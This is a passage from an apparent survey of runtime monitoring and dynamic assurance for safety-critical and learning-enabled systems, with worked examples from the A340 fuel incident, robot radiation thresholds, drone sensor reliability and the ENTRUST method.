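By 2018, the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) had begun to add to these motives. In *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018) expected future systems both to cooperate with other systems and to use more AI. Both changes bring uncertainties that make established safety standards harder to apply.

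One of these uncertainties is the lack of a complete specification. Engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians, but they cannot write a complete rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. So they train a network on examples, which leaves them without a full description to verify the network against. A runtime monitor lacks that description too, so it can only look for indirect signs of trouble, such as a pedestrian who disappears between one video frame and the next.

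The behaviour of a learned component also depends on how closely its surroundings resemble its training data. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will be like past data. A component can also learn something other than what its developers intended. In their example, a programmer believes that a program has learned to reach a goal square on a grid, but it has learned to reach a green square, and the two behaviours are identical until the goal changes colour.

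A system's surroundings also change over time. A detector trained before electric scooters became common may perform worse every year even if its software stays the same. When developers retrain it to correct this, the new version may fail on images that the old one handled, so the earlier test results no longer apply.

Drift and updates justify repeated assessment, but they do not by themselves require a machine to check itself while moving. Developers can test an updated network before installing it and detect slow drift from the records of a whole fleet. Unfamiliar inputs do require a check on board, because a car that meets a strange object may have only seconds to respond.

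Several of NASA's reasons no longer hold if developers freeze a network's weights before release. A frozen network is the same one that the engineers tested, so the argument that assurance should follow design into operation does not apply to it. Engineers also do not have to show that its learning will settle quickly enough. The case for checking it in operation rests on inputs that nobody foresaw. Schumann's work illustrates the change. His Confidence Tool followed a network as it learned in flight. He and Schumann's later paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describes runtime monitoring for a network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line of a runway.

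Researchers have since stated the need more broadly, because the networks have become larger and more general. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots that use foundation models, such as those that interpret images and language together. These are large models trained on broad collections of data. They argue that engineers cannot completely specify or analyse such a system's behaviour by studying the model alone, and that a good benchmark score does not show that the whole machine will behave correctly, or fail safely, in unfamiliar conditions. They propose surrounding the model with components that engineers can verify, including a monitor and a simpler controller that takes over when necessary, instead of trying to prove the model correct.

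Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda, so their paper is better evidence of what researchers think is needed than of what works. As an exception to the general pessimism, they report that researchers have verified some smaller networks together with a model of the machine they control, including one in an emergency braking system. Such a proof covers a stated set of inputs and holds only if the model of the machine is accurate. A runtime monitor can then check whether the present input belongs to that set, which is a much clearer job than judging whether the network is right.

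### An excuse for weak evidence?

Jacklin saw only two options when engineers cannot prove an adaptive controller reliable in all conditions. They can narrow the controller's task until they can test it properly, or they can put it into service with tools that continuously monitor its performance. An obvious objection to the second option is that a developer who has failed to show that a component is safe could add a monitor and ask the authority to accept that instead. Building a monitor may cost far less than finding the missing evidence, so developers would be tempted to do this.

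A runtime check usually depends on work done before the system is used. In the scheme proposed by Zheng and colleagues, engineers use tests to find out how the system fails and to set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes. They also verify the simpler controller in advance. Zheng and colleagues warn that thresholds set this way are not formal guarantees. On the F-15, engineers had to simulate the failure beforehand to discover that their first monitor would allow 10.5 g. Jacklin did not present monitoring as a substitute for proof either. He wrote that learning software had no future in flight control unless someone could prove it highly safe and reliable.

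The reply shows that runtime checks need not weaken assurance before use. Whether they do in practice depends on what evidence an authority requires. The objection is correct if the authority accepts a monitor without evidence of which failures the monitor detects, how quickly it acts and what the system can safely do next.

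## How can a system check the assumptions behind its own safety case?

Rushby's form A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R replaces the hedges in a safety argument, such as "presumably", with explicit assumptions. Some advocates of safety cases prefer to keep the hedges, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument attaches a qualifier to a conclusion and lists the circumstances that would rebut it. Rushby objects that theorem provers and similar tools cannot process such qualifiers. He also thinks that the doubts in a safety case, unlike those in ethics or aesthetics, concern facts that the engineers do not know.

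In this form, everything to the left of the symbol ⊢ is a hypothesis, which the proof uses but does not establish. For the cargo hold, the argument might contain:

- A₁: at most one smoke detector is faulty at any time
- A₂: the gas bottles are above their minimum pressure
- S: the design of the fire system
- R: the system detects a fire within the set time and suppresses it until landing

A hypothesis identifies the one condition in doubt, while the word "presumably" weakens the whole conclusion without showing where the doubt lies. The condition is either true or false at each moment of a flight, and a program can check it if engineers state it in terms of something the aircraft measures, such as bottle pressure.

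The meaning of an alarm depends on whether an assumption or R has been violated. If A₂ is false, the theorem no longer supports R, but R may still hold, since a leaking bottle does no harm on a flight without a fire. Rushby therefore suggests a range of responses to a violated assumption, from logging it and waiting for clearer signs of a problem to starting a repair. By contrast, if R fails and the proof is correct, either an assumption is false or the real system differs from S. Monitoring R can therefore reveal the effects of a false assumption that no sensor can observe, but usually later than a direct check would.

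### Departures from tested behaviour

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby doubts that the aircraft could have checked this assumption directly, because detecting which components are faulty is not always feasible. For such cases he proposes anomaly monitoring, which looks for departures from the software's usual behaviour.

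The technique comes from computer security, where unusual behaviour reveals that a program is infected. Engineers first build a model of the program's normal behaviour. The model can be as simple as a list of which steps directly follow which others, or it can consist of invariants, which are relations between the program's variables that always hold. The monitor raises an alarm when the running program takes steps in an order that is not on the list or breaks an invariant.

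Security tools often build this model by analysing the program's code. This works because the code was sound until a virus changed it. In a safety-critical system, the fault has been in the code from the start. Suppose a fuel program should read a tank's level before opening a valve, but a programmer's mistake lets it skip the reading after a restart. An analysis of the code would list "restart, open valve" as a possible sequence, so the monitor would accept it as normal.

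Rushby therefore builds the model from the program's behaviour during testing. Engineers test critical software thoroughly, so the recorded behaviour should include nearly all legitimate behaviour. It should not include the faulty sequence, because the engineers would have noticed and corrected the fault if it had occurred in a test.

This reasoning assumes that engineers notice every fault a test triggers. If the valve opened without a reading during a test and the level happened to be right, the faulty sequence would enter the record as normal. A legitimate case that nobody tested can also trigger a false alarm. When that is the more likely explanation, Rushby recommends logging the anomaly instead of acting on it.

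### What a monitor can detect

The remaining option, which Rushby prefers to monitoring the requirements of individual programs, is to monitor the safety case's claims about the whole system. Aircraft manufacturers can take such claims from their hazard analyses and from fault trees, which trace a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Some claims cannot be monitored, however good the sensors are. A monitor has only a finite record of what has happened so far, and for these claims no finite record can show whether they are true or false.

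A safety property, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens, for example that a tank never holds less than 1,000 kg of fuel. Any violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it, so a monitor can report it. But while the system is still running, the monitor can't confirm that the property holds.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the pump eventually runs". A monitor can confirm that the pump has run, but it can never report a violation, because the pump might still start later.

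Some properties cannot be confirmed or refuted by any finite record. One example is "whenever a tank runs low, it is eventually refilled". A tank that is low now may be refilled later, and a tank that is full now may later run low and stay low. Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further finite observation could still confirm or refute it, so this property is not monitorable. The log of a completed flight does show whether the tank was refilled, but too late to help the crew.

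A deadline solves the problem by turning a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "Whenever a tank runs low, it is refilled within ten minutes" is a safety property because it is violated once ten minutes pass without a refill. Rushby points out that most critical systems control something in real time, so their liveness properties usually have a natural deadline. Engineers still have to set the deadline based on how long the system can safely wait.

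### An Airbus with fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 carrying 311 people from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands. A second engine began to fail about 12 minutes later, although the aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel on board. Barnett, who led the British investigation, reconstructed the failure in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007).

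Each engine on this aircraft draws fuel from its own inner tank, and the fuel system refills the inner tanks from the other tanks. Two computers can manage the refilling, but only the "master" sends commands to the pumps and valves. Each computer continuously rates its own health, and the healthier one becomes master. When the tank for engine 1 falls below 17,200 kg, the master should open a valve to let in fuel from the centre tank, then close it at 18,200 kg.

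Automatic transfers stopped at 19:34 UTC, about three hours after take-off. After that, the fuel in engine 1's tank fell below one limit after another.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank for engine 1 | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Transfer from the centre tank, or a warning that it had failed |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Transfer from the tail tank, or a warning |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from the outer tank, or a warning |
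| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low-fuel warning |

None of this happened. The tank was empty at 03:28, and the engine ran down about 40 seconds later. When the second engine began to fail, the commander opened the valves that let engines share fuel, and that engine recovered. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

Barnett concluded that the master had lost the outputs that control the pumps and valves and, most probably, those that carry warnings. It remained master, probably because the other computer had an even worse health rating. The aircraft had a backup low-fuel signal from separate electronics, but the warning computers ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data. The pilots had looked at the fuel display six times during the flight, for about 12 seconds at most. They did not recall any amber figures, but the display relied on the master to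 turn low readings amber.

Rushby uses the incident to argue for monitoring at system level. He thinks the fuel computers' requirements were faulty, so a monitor that checked the software against them would have found nothing wrong. Barnett's findings support this for the rules that selected the master and suppressed the backup signal. But he also found a programming error. A checking processor inside the master was meant to shut the master down if the low-fuel warning failed to go out, and the error in that version of the software prevented this. A monitor that checked the software against its requirements might have caught the error, but only at about 02:58, half an hour before the engine ran down.

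A property about the fuel itself covers all these causes. Let q be the fuel in the tank for engine 1 and c the fuel in the centre tank, both in kilograms:

□ ((q < 17,200 ∧ c > 1,000) → ◇≤10 min (q ≥ 17,200))

The symbol □ means "at all times", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and ◇≤10 min means "at some point in the next ten minutes". The formula means that whenever the tank is below its refill level and the centre tank still has fuel to transfer, the tank must return to that level within ten minutes. The 17,200 kg figure comes from the aircraft's design. The ten minutes and the 1,000 kg are illustrative, and engineers would set them based on the speed of the pumps.

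Without the deadline, no monitor could have reported a violation, because even with the tank empty at 03:28, fuel could still have arrived later. Some did, once the pilots transferred it by hand. A monitor checking the deadline would have raised an alarm at 19:51, when the centre tank held 5,312 kg and engine 1 had more than seven and a half hours left to run.

Runtime verification tools can generate such a monitor from the formula. The result is a small program with one timer:

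1. When q is below 17,200 and c is above 1,000, start the timer if it is not already running.
2. If q returns to 17,200 or more, stop the timer and reset it.
3. If the timer reaches ten minutes, report a violation.

This takes the same small amount of memory however long the flight lasts. The tool guarantees that the program matches the formula, but engineers still have to choose the program's inputs. On the A340, both computers correctly calculated which valves should open, but the commands never took effect. A monitor that read the calculated commands would have detected no fault. The fuel quantities were a better signal and remained available from the other computer throughout the flight.

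The alarm must also be able to reach the crew. The A340 already had a suitable low-fuel check, but the warning depended on the computer that had failed. Barnett recommended that airliners have a low-fuel warning independent of the fuel control system. European rules already required a low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and on all helicopters, but not on large aeroplanes. The European aviation safety agency's *CRD to NPA 2011-13* (2012), part of later work on new rules, says that crews should learn of a fuel system failure early enough to correct it before fuel runs low, and that the low-fuel alert is only their last chance. This favours a check on fuel transfers, which would have alerted the A340's pilots about seven hours earlier than the low-fuel warning would have.

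### Searching the argument for weak points

Engineers can easily write the right property after an incident. To help them do so beforehand, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose going through the safety case element by element and asking what could undermine each one in operation. They call each answer a challenge. For each challenge, engineers then decide what evidence would show that it had occurred, what to monitor to get that evidence, and what result should trigger a response.

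Their example is a self-driving car whose safety case claims that its object detector meets a safety requirement. Four of the challenges lead to these monitors:

| Claim | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets the requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Actual conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
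| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone has modified the car | Changes to sensors or processors | Notice of a modification |
| Engineers developed the detector soundly | The software has changed since | Software version | An unapproved version is running |

Some of these checks can run on the car, while others are office or workshop procedures. When a trigger occurs, people assess which parts of the safety case it affects. They may find a rebuttal, for example that other sensors compensated for the missed pedestrians. Otherwise they have to act, perhaps by lowering the car's speed, keeping it out of certain conditions or, in an extreme case, taking the fleet off the road.

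Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose the 10% margin because the detector did comfortably better in tests than the requirement demanded. After a 10% decline, it would still meet the requirement, but the decline would warn that something had changed. The trigger is reliable only if it covers enough driving. Suppose the expected rate from testing is ten misses per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently. Chance alone would then produce twelve or more misses in about 30% of 1,000-mile stretches, so the trigger would often raise false alarms. Over a million miles, a 10% excess would almost certainly reflect a real decline. The fleet also needs another way to find missed pedestrians, because the detector cannot report its own misses.

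The method links each monitor to the claim it protects, so a reviewer can see which claims have no monitor. It cannot show that the list of challenges is complete, because engineers have to think of each one. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave its effectiveness in service to later work. For the A340, an engineer would have had to imagine a computer that lost its outputs but remained master. Challenging the top-level claim that every engine receives fuel would have been easier, and that challenge leads directly to a monitor on the tanks. This is a good reason to begin the search for challenges at the top of the argument.

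Other researchers start from the hazards or attach thresholds directly to claims. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* describes a process in which engineers model the hazards formally and use a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a model, to work out the monitor's rules. The process also takes into account how much freedom the rules leave the system, since a monitor that intervenes too readily can make a machine useless. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, link claims about a traffic cone detector to "safety performance indicators", which are measurements with a threshold.

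### Acting before the limit

A monitor that only reports violations may do so too late to help. If a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, an alarm at 10 metres leaves almost no room to brake. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an "enforcer", a component between the controller and the car that can delay, block or add commands.

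In one example, a car with a faulty cruise control starts 95 metres behind another car travelling at a steady 50 km/h, and the cruise control keeps ordering acceleration. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. The enforcer permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres, so it delays the first command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown enough. It later blocks another acceleration command at 79 metres, and soon afterwards adds a command to slow down.

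The enforcer chooses these moments by calculating ahead with a model of how the cars move. The example assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the guarantee again has the form A₁, S ⊢ R. On a real road, the system would also have to monitor that assumption.

### A robot in a nuclear store

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing the links between claims and monitors inside the safety case itself. A claim can carry a condition for a monitor to evaluate and an identifier that connects it to the monitor's log. If the condition fails, the claim's label changes to "reopened", and engineers use a cost estimate attached to the claim to plan how to replace the evidence. This runtime part is still a proposal, but the team has implemented the design-time part, which is software that rewrites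 parts of the argument when formal verification results change.

One example of the approach is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. If the reading exceeds a threshold R₁, the robot slows down. If it exceeds a higher threshold R₂, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. A similar robot, with invented figures, can show how one safety argument leads to a check that runs while the robot operates.

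**Claim.** The robot's electronics receive no more than 1 gray of radiation per patrol. (The gray is a unit of absorbed dose.)

The proof assumes that the dose rate along the route never exceeds 0.5 gray per hour (A₁) and that a patrol lasts no more than two hours (A₂). Multiplying these limits gives a maximum dose of 0.5 × 2 = 1 gray per patrol.

**Signal.** The robot can check A₁ with its radiation sensor, which may read up to 10% too low.

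Suppose the dose rate can rise by 0.05 gray per hour while the robot takes a reading and comes to a stop. The robot must therefore react by the time the true rate reaches 0.45 gray per hour. The sensor may show only 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 at that point, so the engineers set the threshold at 0.4.

To protect this claim, the robot should drive back the way it came if it has time to leave within the two hours. Stopping to wait, as the robot in the nuclear store does above R₂, protects A₁ but can break A₂. If the robot waits six hours at 0.45 gray per hour, it receives 2.7 gray, and the claim fails even though the dose rate never exceeded its limit. Slowing down also lengthens the patrol, but has a smaller effect. If the robot has to stop, perhaps to avoid entering a forbidden zone, the safety case must also assume that someone will retrieve it before the two hours are up.

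## What is a model at runtime, and how does a system reason with one?

Engineers calculated the robot's threshold of 0.4 gray per hour in advance, using figures for the sensor's error and the robot's stopping time. If the brakes wear and the robot takes longer to stop, the threshold becomes too high, but the monitor keeps applying it. Engineers could instead give the robot the calculation, so that it can work out a new threshold when one of the figures changes. The robot then needs a description of itself that it can update and calculate with, which researchers call a model at runtime.

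### A description linked to the system

In the usual definition, from Blair, Bencomo and France (2009), a model at runtime is a self-representation of a system, causally connected to it, that emphasises the system's structure, behaviour or goals from the perspective of the problem.

A drone's self-representation might list its sensors, which ones are working and how often each one fails. Many researchers also include the drone's surroundings, because its requirements may depend on the wind as much as on its motors.

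The idea of a causal connection comes from Pattie Maes's work on programs that inspect and change themselves. *Models@run.time*, by Bencomo, Götz and Song, adopts her definition, in which a change in either the system or its representation leads to a corresponding effect on the other. If the drone's camera fails, its entry in the model changes to "failed". If a planning program changes the entry for the spare camera from "off" to "on", the spare camera starts.

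Unlike the program's ordinary data, a model describes the drone in the terms people use to state its task, such as "camera" and "failure rate". The flight computer's memory also describes the drone, but as millions of numbers that make sense only to someone who knows the code. Safety arguments use the same terms as the model, so engineers can connect a value in the model to an assumption in the argument.

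*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of connection between a model and the system it represents. A descriptive connection updates the model when the system changes, while a prescriptive connection changes the system when the model changes. A monitor needs only the descriptive connection, and an error in its model causes a false alarm or a missed one. With a prescriptive connection, an error in the model can move the controls, so engineers also have to assure the software that carries changes from the model to the machine.

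Bencomo, Götz and Song classified 271 papers on models at runtime published up to the end of 2017. They found that 124 used models to make systems adaptive, 42 used them to assure properties of a running system, and 126 had no case study. Enterprise software was the most common subject of the case studies, with 23 papers, while robotics had six. Much of the early experience therefore comes from business software, where a wrong model costs money but seldom injures anyone.

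### Logs, simulators and digital twins

A log also follows the system, but it only records what has happened. Editing it has no effect on the machine, and it can't show what would happen if the drone switched cameras. A simulator can show this, but engineers usually set its inputs by hand, so it describes the drone as they last knew it. A model at runtime can make the same kind of prediction from current values.

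A digital twin is harder to distinguish from a model at runtime. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) classifies digital representations by how automatically data flows and in which direction. A "digital model" has no automatic link to the physical system. A "digital shadow" receives data from it automatically, and a digital twin can also send corrections or commands back. By this classification, a digital twin has the same two-way link as a model at runtime.

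A model at runtime is part of the system it describes, and the system uses it in its own decisions. Michael, Cleophas and colleagues, in *Model-Driven Engineering for Digital Twins*, describe a digital twin as a whole software system, with models, data and services such as forecasts and displays. A twin can represent something that cannot hold a description of itself, such as a bridge or a human heart. A twin built for design work may go out of use before anyone builds the real object. The two categories overlap, since digital twins have no single accepted definition and a twin may itself use models at runtime.

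### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Adaptive software commonly uses its model in a loop of four steps, which engineers abbreviate as MAPE-K. The K stands for "knowledge", the store of information that all four steps share, and the model is part of it. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, explain the loop with a drone that is running low on energy:

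1. Monitoring records the state of the drone and its surroundings, including the battery level.
2. Analysis compares this state with the requirements and finds that the drone might crash if it carries on.
3. Planning works out a response, which here is to abandon the mission and land.
4. Execution sends the commands that carry out the plan.

Monitoring uses the descriptive connection and execution uses the prescriptive one. Between these two steps, the software works only on the model, so it can compare several responses without moving the drone. This ability to compare responses is the main thing a model adds to the monitors described earlier. A monitor with one fixed response needs only measurements, but choosing between responses requires predictions about situations the drone is not yet in.

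The loop normally runs above the ordinary controls. It might select a speed, for example, while a conventional controller holds the vehicle at that speed. Engineers can then assess the controller by established methods, and the loop can take a second or two to decide because the controller keeps the vehicle under control in the meantime.

### Checking a probability again during operation

Many requirements concern probabilities, because no sensor works every time. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues made an early case for continually verifying the decisions of adaptive software in critical uses. Their proposed technique recalculates such probabilities from observations of the running system. Gerasimou (2016) uses it in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* to control how a system adapts.

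Suppose a drone must obtain a height reading with a probability of at least 0.999. It tries its primary sensor, and if that fails, it tries a backup. Engineers can describe this as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state. This chain has four states: "trying primary", "trying backup", "success" and "failure".

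The engineers write the requirement as P≥0.999 [F success], where F means "eventually". A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model, then adds up the chances of all the paths that lead to success. If p is the reliability of the primary sensor and b that of the backup, there are two such paths:

P(success) = p + (1 − p) × b

| Situation | p | b | P(success) | Requirement met? |
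|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | Yes |
| After monitoring revises p | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.9985 | No |
| After switching to another backup | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.9994 | Yes |

The loop produces these rows one after another. Monitoring lowers the reliability estimate for the primary sensor from 0.99 to 0.97. Analysis puts the new value into the model and finds that the requirement no longer holds. Planning tries the available alternatives in the model and finds that a different backup, with a reliability of 0.98, would satisfy the requirement again. The drone switches to that backup only after these steps.

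A simple monitor with a limit of 0.98 for the primary sensor could have raised the same alarm, but that limit is correct only while the backup's reliability is 0.95. With the better backup, the primary could fall to 0.95 before the drone violated the requirement. With the model, engineers don't need to set a separate limit for every combination of parts.

Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, also calculate how strongly each value affects the result. In the second row, raising the primary's reliability by 0.01 would add 0.0005 to the probability of success, while raising the backup's by the same amount would add 0.0003. A system can use these figures to decide which repair to try first.

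### Where the numbers come from

The drone has to estimate p from its own readings. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe a standard method, which treats the engineers' initial estimate as if it came from a number of earlier readings:

new estimate = (n₀ × p₀ + s) ÷ (n₀ + n)

Here p₀ is the initial estimate, n₀ is the number of readings that estimate is weighted as, and s is the number of successes in n new readings. If p₀ is 0.99, n₀ is 100 and the sensor succeeds in 968 of 1,000 new readings, the estimate falls to (99 + 968) ÷ 1,100 = 0.97, and the drone detects the violation.

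More confident engineers might have set n₀ to 10,000. The same readings would then give an estimate of 0.988 and a probability of success of 0.9994, so the drone would detect no problem. The result depends on the engineers' judgement, before the drone is used, of how quickly evidence from operation should override the original figure.

The formula for P(success) also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, because it uses the same value of b whether or not the primary sensor has just failed. Suppose that fog causes half of the primary sensor's failures and also blinds the backup. The true probability of success is then at most 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985, so readings fail at least 25 times as often as the 0.9994 in the table implies. Monitoring each sensor separately would not reveal this, because the backup could still work 98% of the time overall, with fog causing it to fail on 1.5%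 of readings and other problems on 0.5%.

The drone could instead estimate b using only the occasions when the primary has failed. This is the probability that the Markov chain requires, and it would include the effect of fog. But with a primary reliability of 0.97, a thousand readings include only about 30 primary failures, too few to tell a backup reliability of 0.98 from one of 0.95. Engineers therefore still have to look for common causes at design time.

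### Systems that can try again

The drone's chain has only two successful paths, but many systems can repeat a step. Gerasimou and Zhao's example is a robot that picks fruit. It moves into position with probability a, and its attempt to pick the fruit then fails with probability f. After a failed attempt, it starts again with probability r and otherwise gives up. The number of attempts has no limit, so nobody can list all the paths.

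The solution is to write an equation for the probability of success, P. The robot must first reach its position. It then either succeeds at once or fails, tries again and has the same chance as at the beginning:

P = a × ((1 − f) + f × r × P)

Solving for P gives:

P = a(1 − f) ÷ (1 − afr)

With illustrative values of 0.9 for a, 0.2 for f and 0.5 for r, the robot succeeds with probability 0.79. If the fruit becomes harder to grip and f rises to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.73.

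A model checker can derive a formula like this before the robot is in use, when there is time for a long calculation. The running robot then only has to insert the latest values. This technique is called parametric model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists it among the methods that researchers have applied to adaptive systems, along with methods that verify many configurations together.

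The initial values are often hard to obtain because experts may not know how often one step of a process fails. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool, EPIK, starts from observable results, such as an average success rate of 0.8 over 200 missions, and searches for step probabilities that would produce them. These design-time estimates are the starting point for updates during operation.

### ENTRUST

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) combines runtime verification with an assurance case. Its method, ENTRUST, has seven stages, five of which take place before the system starts to adapt.

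The engineers first build two sets of models. One set describes the four steps of the loop as diagrams of states, transitions and time limits. The other consists of Markov models of the system and its surroundings, with blanks for values unknown until the system is running.

They then use the model checker UPPAAL to verify the loop itself, checking, for example, that it never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out analysis whenever analysis is needed. The second property has no deadline, so no monitor could report a violation of it, but a model checker can settle it by examining every state that the model of the loop can reach. To avoid errors in translating the verified models into code, a program called a virtual machine runs them directly. The evidence that the virtual machine itself works correctly comes from tests.

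The engineers also prepare a partial assurance argument from a template. Its top claim is that the system always meets its requirements. The two supporting claims are that the present configuration meets them and that the loop will find and adopt a suitable configuration after a change. At this stage, the engineers fill in the evidence about the loop but leave the evidence about particular configurations blank. Finally, they install the system, preferably in a fallback configuration.

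One case study is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that can all measure the same property of the sea, such as its temperature. The vehicle can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

- take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres
- use no more than 120 joules on its sensors per 10 metres
- among the configurations that satisfy both limits, choose the one with the lowest combined cost in energy and time
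- stop if it has not found a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate

UPPAAL verified the last requirement in advance, because the rule for stopping is the same whatever the sensors do. The other three depend on the current measurement rates, so the vehicle has to check them itself with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. It covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements, enough to leave 20 accurate ones. Sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second. The total drops to about 18, which is too few even if all are accurate.

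The vehicle enters the new rate in its model and checks 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each). It discards those that break either limit and selects the one that minimises its objective function, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The plan is to switch on sensor 1, switch off sensor 3, and then change speed. The check concerns the expected number of measurements, so a single 10-metre stretch can still yield fewer than 20.

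PRISM's results then fill the blanks in the assurance argument. The completed argument gives the configuration in use and the evidence that it meets each requirement, and the vehicle stores a version for every reconfiguration. An auditor can later see why the vehicle changed its sensors, and in a supervised system an operator can examine the argument before approving a major change. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle responds correctly to commands and that the requirements are correct and complete, and they leave both assumptions to conventional assurance.

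The other case study is a currency trading system that chooses between two providers for each of six services, giving 64 configurations. A trade must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than five seconds. When the reliability of one market data provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the system switched to a provider with a reliability of 0.995. This gain in reliability left enough margin to use a faster but slightly less reliable provider for another service. A system that checked each service against a separate limit would have missed this option.

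### Did it choose well, and how quickly?

Calinescu and colleagues tested both systems with simulated failures and recoveries. For the underwater vehicle, they also varied the number of sensors from three to six and ran 30 experiments for each number, with random energy figures and cost weights. The vehicle adopted a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped until a sensor recovered. If it had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres in three periods when sensors were degraded.

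These results are good evidence that the loop calculates correctly from the figures it receives. They are weaker evidence of safety at sea, because the researchers generated the failures and confirmed that the sensors reported every change accurately. A vehicle that never adapts is also a weak baseline, and a table of configurations worked out in advance, like the gain schedules in conventional flight software, would be a more demanding comparison.

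The design-time checks typically took several minutes per property, and always less than 12. During operation, a laptop verified all the configurations in less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle (under 10 milliseconds each) and less than two seconds for the trading system (under 30 milliseconds each).

The researchers consider this acceptable because changes are infrequent and the system can use its fallback while it calculates. An underwater vehicle can wait in the water, and a trading system can skip an order. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it would need a fallback that keeps it flying safely for as long as verification might take.

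### Fewer unknowns, but growing models

Cheng and colleagues argue that runtime verification can avoid some of the "state space explosion", in which the number of cases multiplies with each variable added. Many variables that are unknown at design time have known values during operation, so the system can ignore their other possible values. This is a more precise form of Rushby's argument that a check during operation has to cover fewer cases.

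Engineers could practically verify every configuration of ENTRUST's vehicle in advance and store the results in a table if they allowed ten possible measurement rates for each sensor. The three sensors would have 1,000 combinations of rates, and each combination would need 147 checks, for a total of 147,000. At 10 milliseconds per check, this would take about 25 minutes.

With six sensors, there are a million combinations of rates and, at the same 21 speeds, 1,323 configurations. The engineers would need more than 1.3 billion checks, or about five months at the same checking speed. The running vehicle needs only 1,323 checks because it checks each configuration only at its current rates.

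But even those would take about 13 seconds, far beyond the two-second limit, so the vehicle would often stop before it had checked every option. Knowing the current rates means the vehicle doesn't have to check each configuration at every possible rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of configurations or the size of each model. If the model of one sensor has seven states, three sensors together have up to 343 combinations of states and six have up to 117,649, so each check also becomes slower as sensors are added. Calinescu and colleagues found that the time grew exponentially, and judged their implementation suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations.

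A runtime result covers only the current values, so the system has to repeat the verification when they change, whereas a proof prepared at design time can cover a whole range of conditions. Calinescu and colleagues point to ways of reducing this repeated effort. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, storing recent results and verifying likely future configurations in advance cut the average time to choose a new configuration by more than a factor of ten in many scenarios.

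Building the model can take longer than checking it. Pekaric and colleagues tested software that works out how a fault or a cyberattack could make a drone fail, for example by injuring someone. To build its model, the software searches a database of about 272,400 known software weaknesses for those that affect the drone, and combines them with diagrams of possible faults drawn by engineers. Checking the resulting model took three to four seconds, but the complete process took about 15 minutes, mostly because of the database search and an inventory of the installed software.

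The drone has to repeat those slow steps only when its software or the database changes. It could therefore reassess a known configuration in flight, but a newly installed component would need a check on the ground. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, a 2026 study of design-time methods, similarly found that preparation took most of the time for more complex models, although its tests mostly finished within a second.

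### Controllers written by language models

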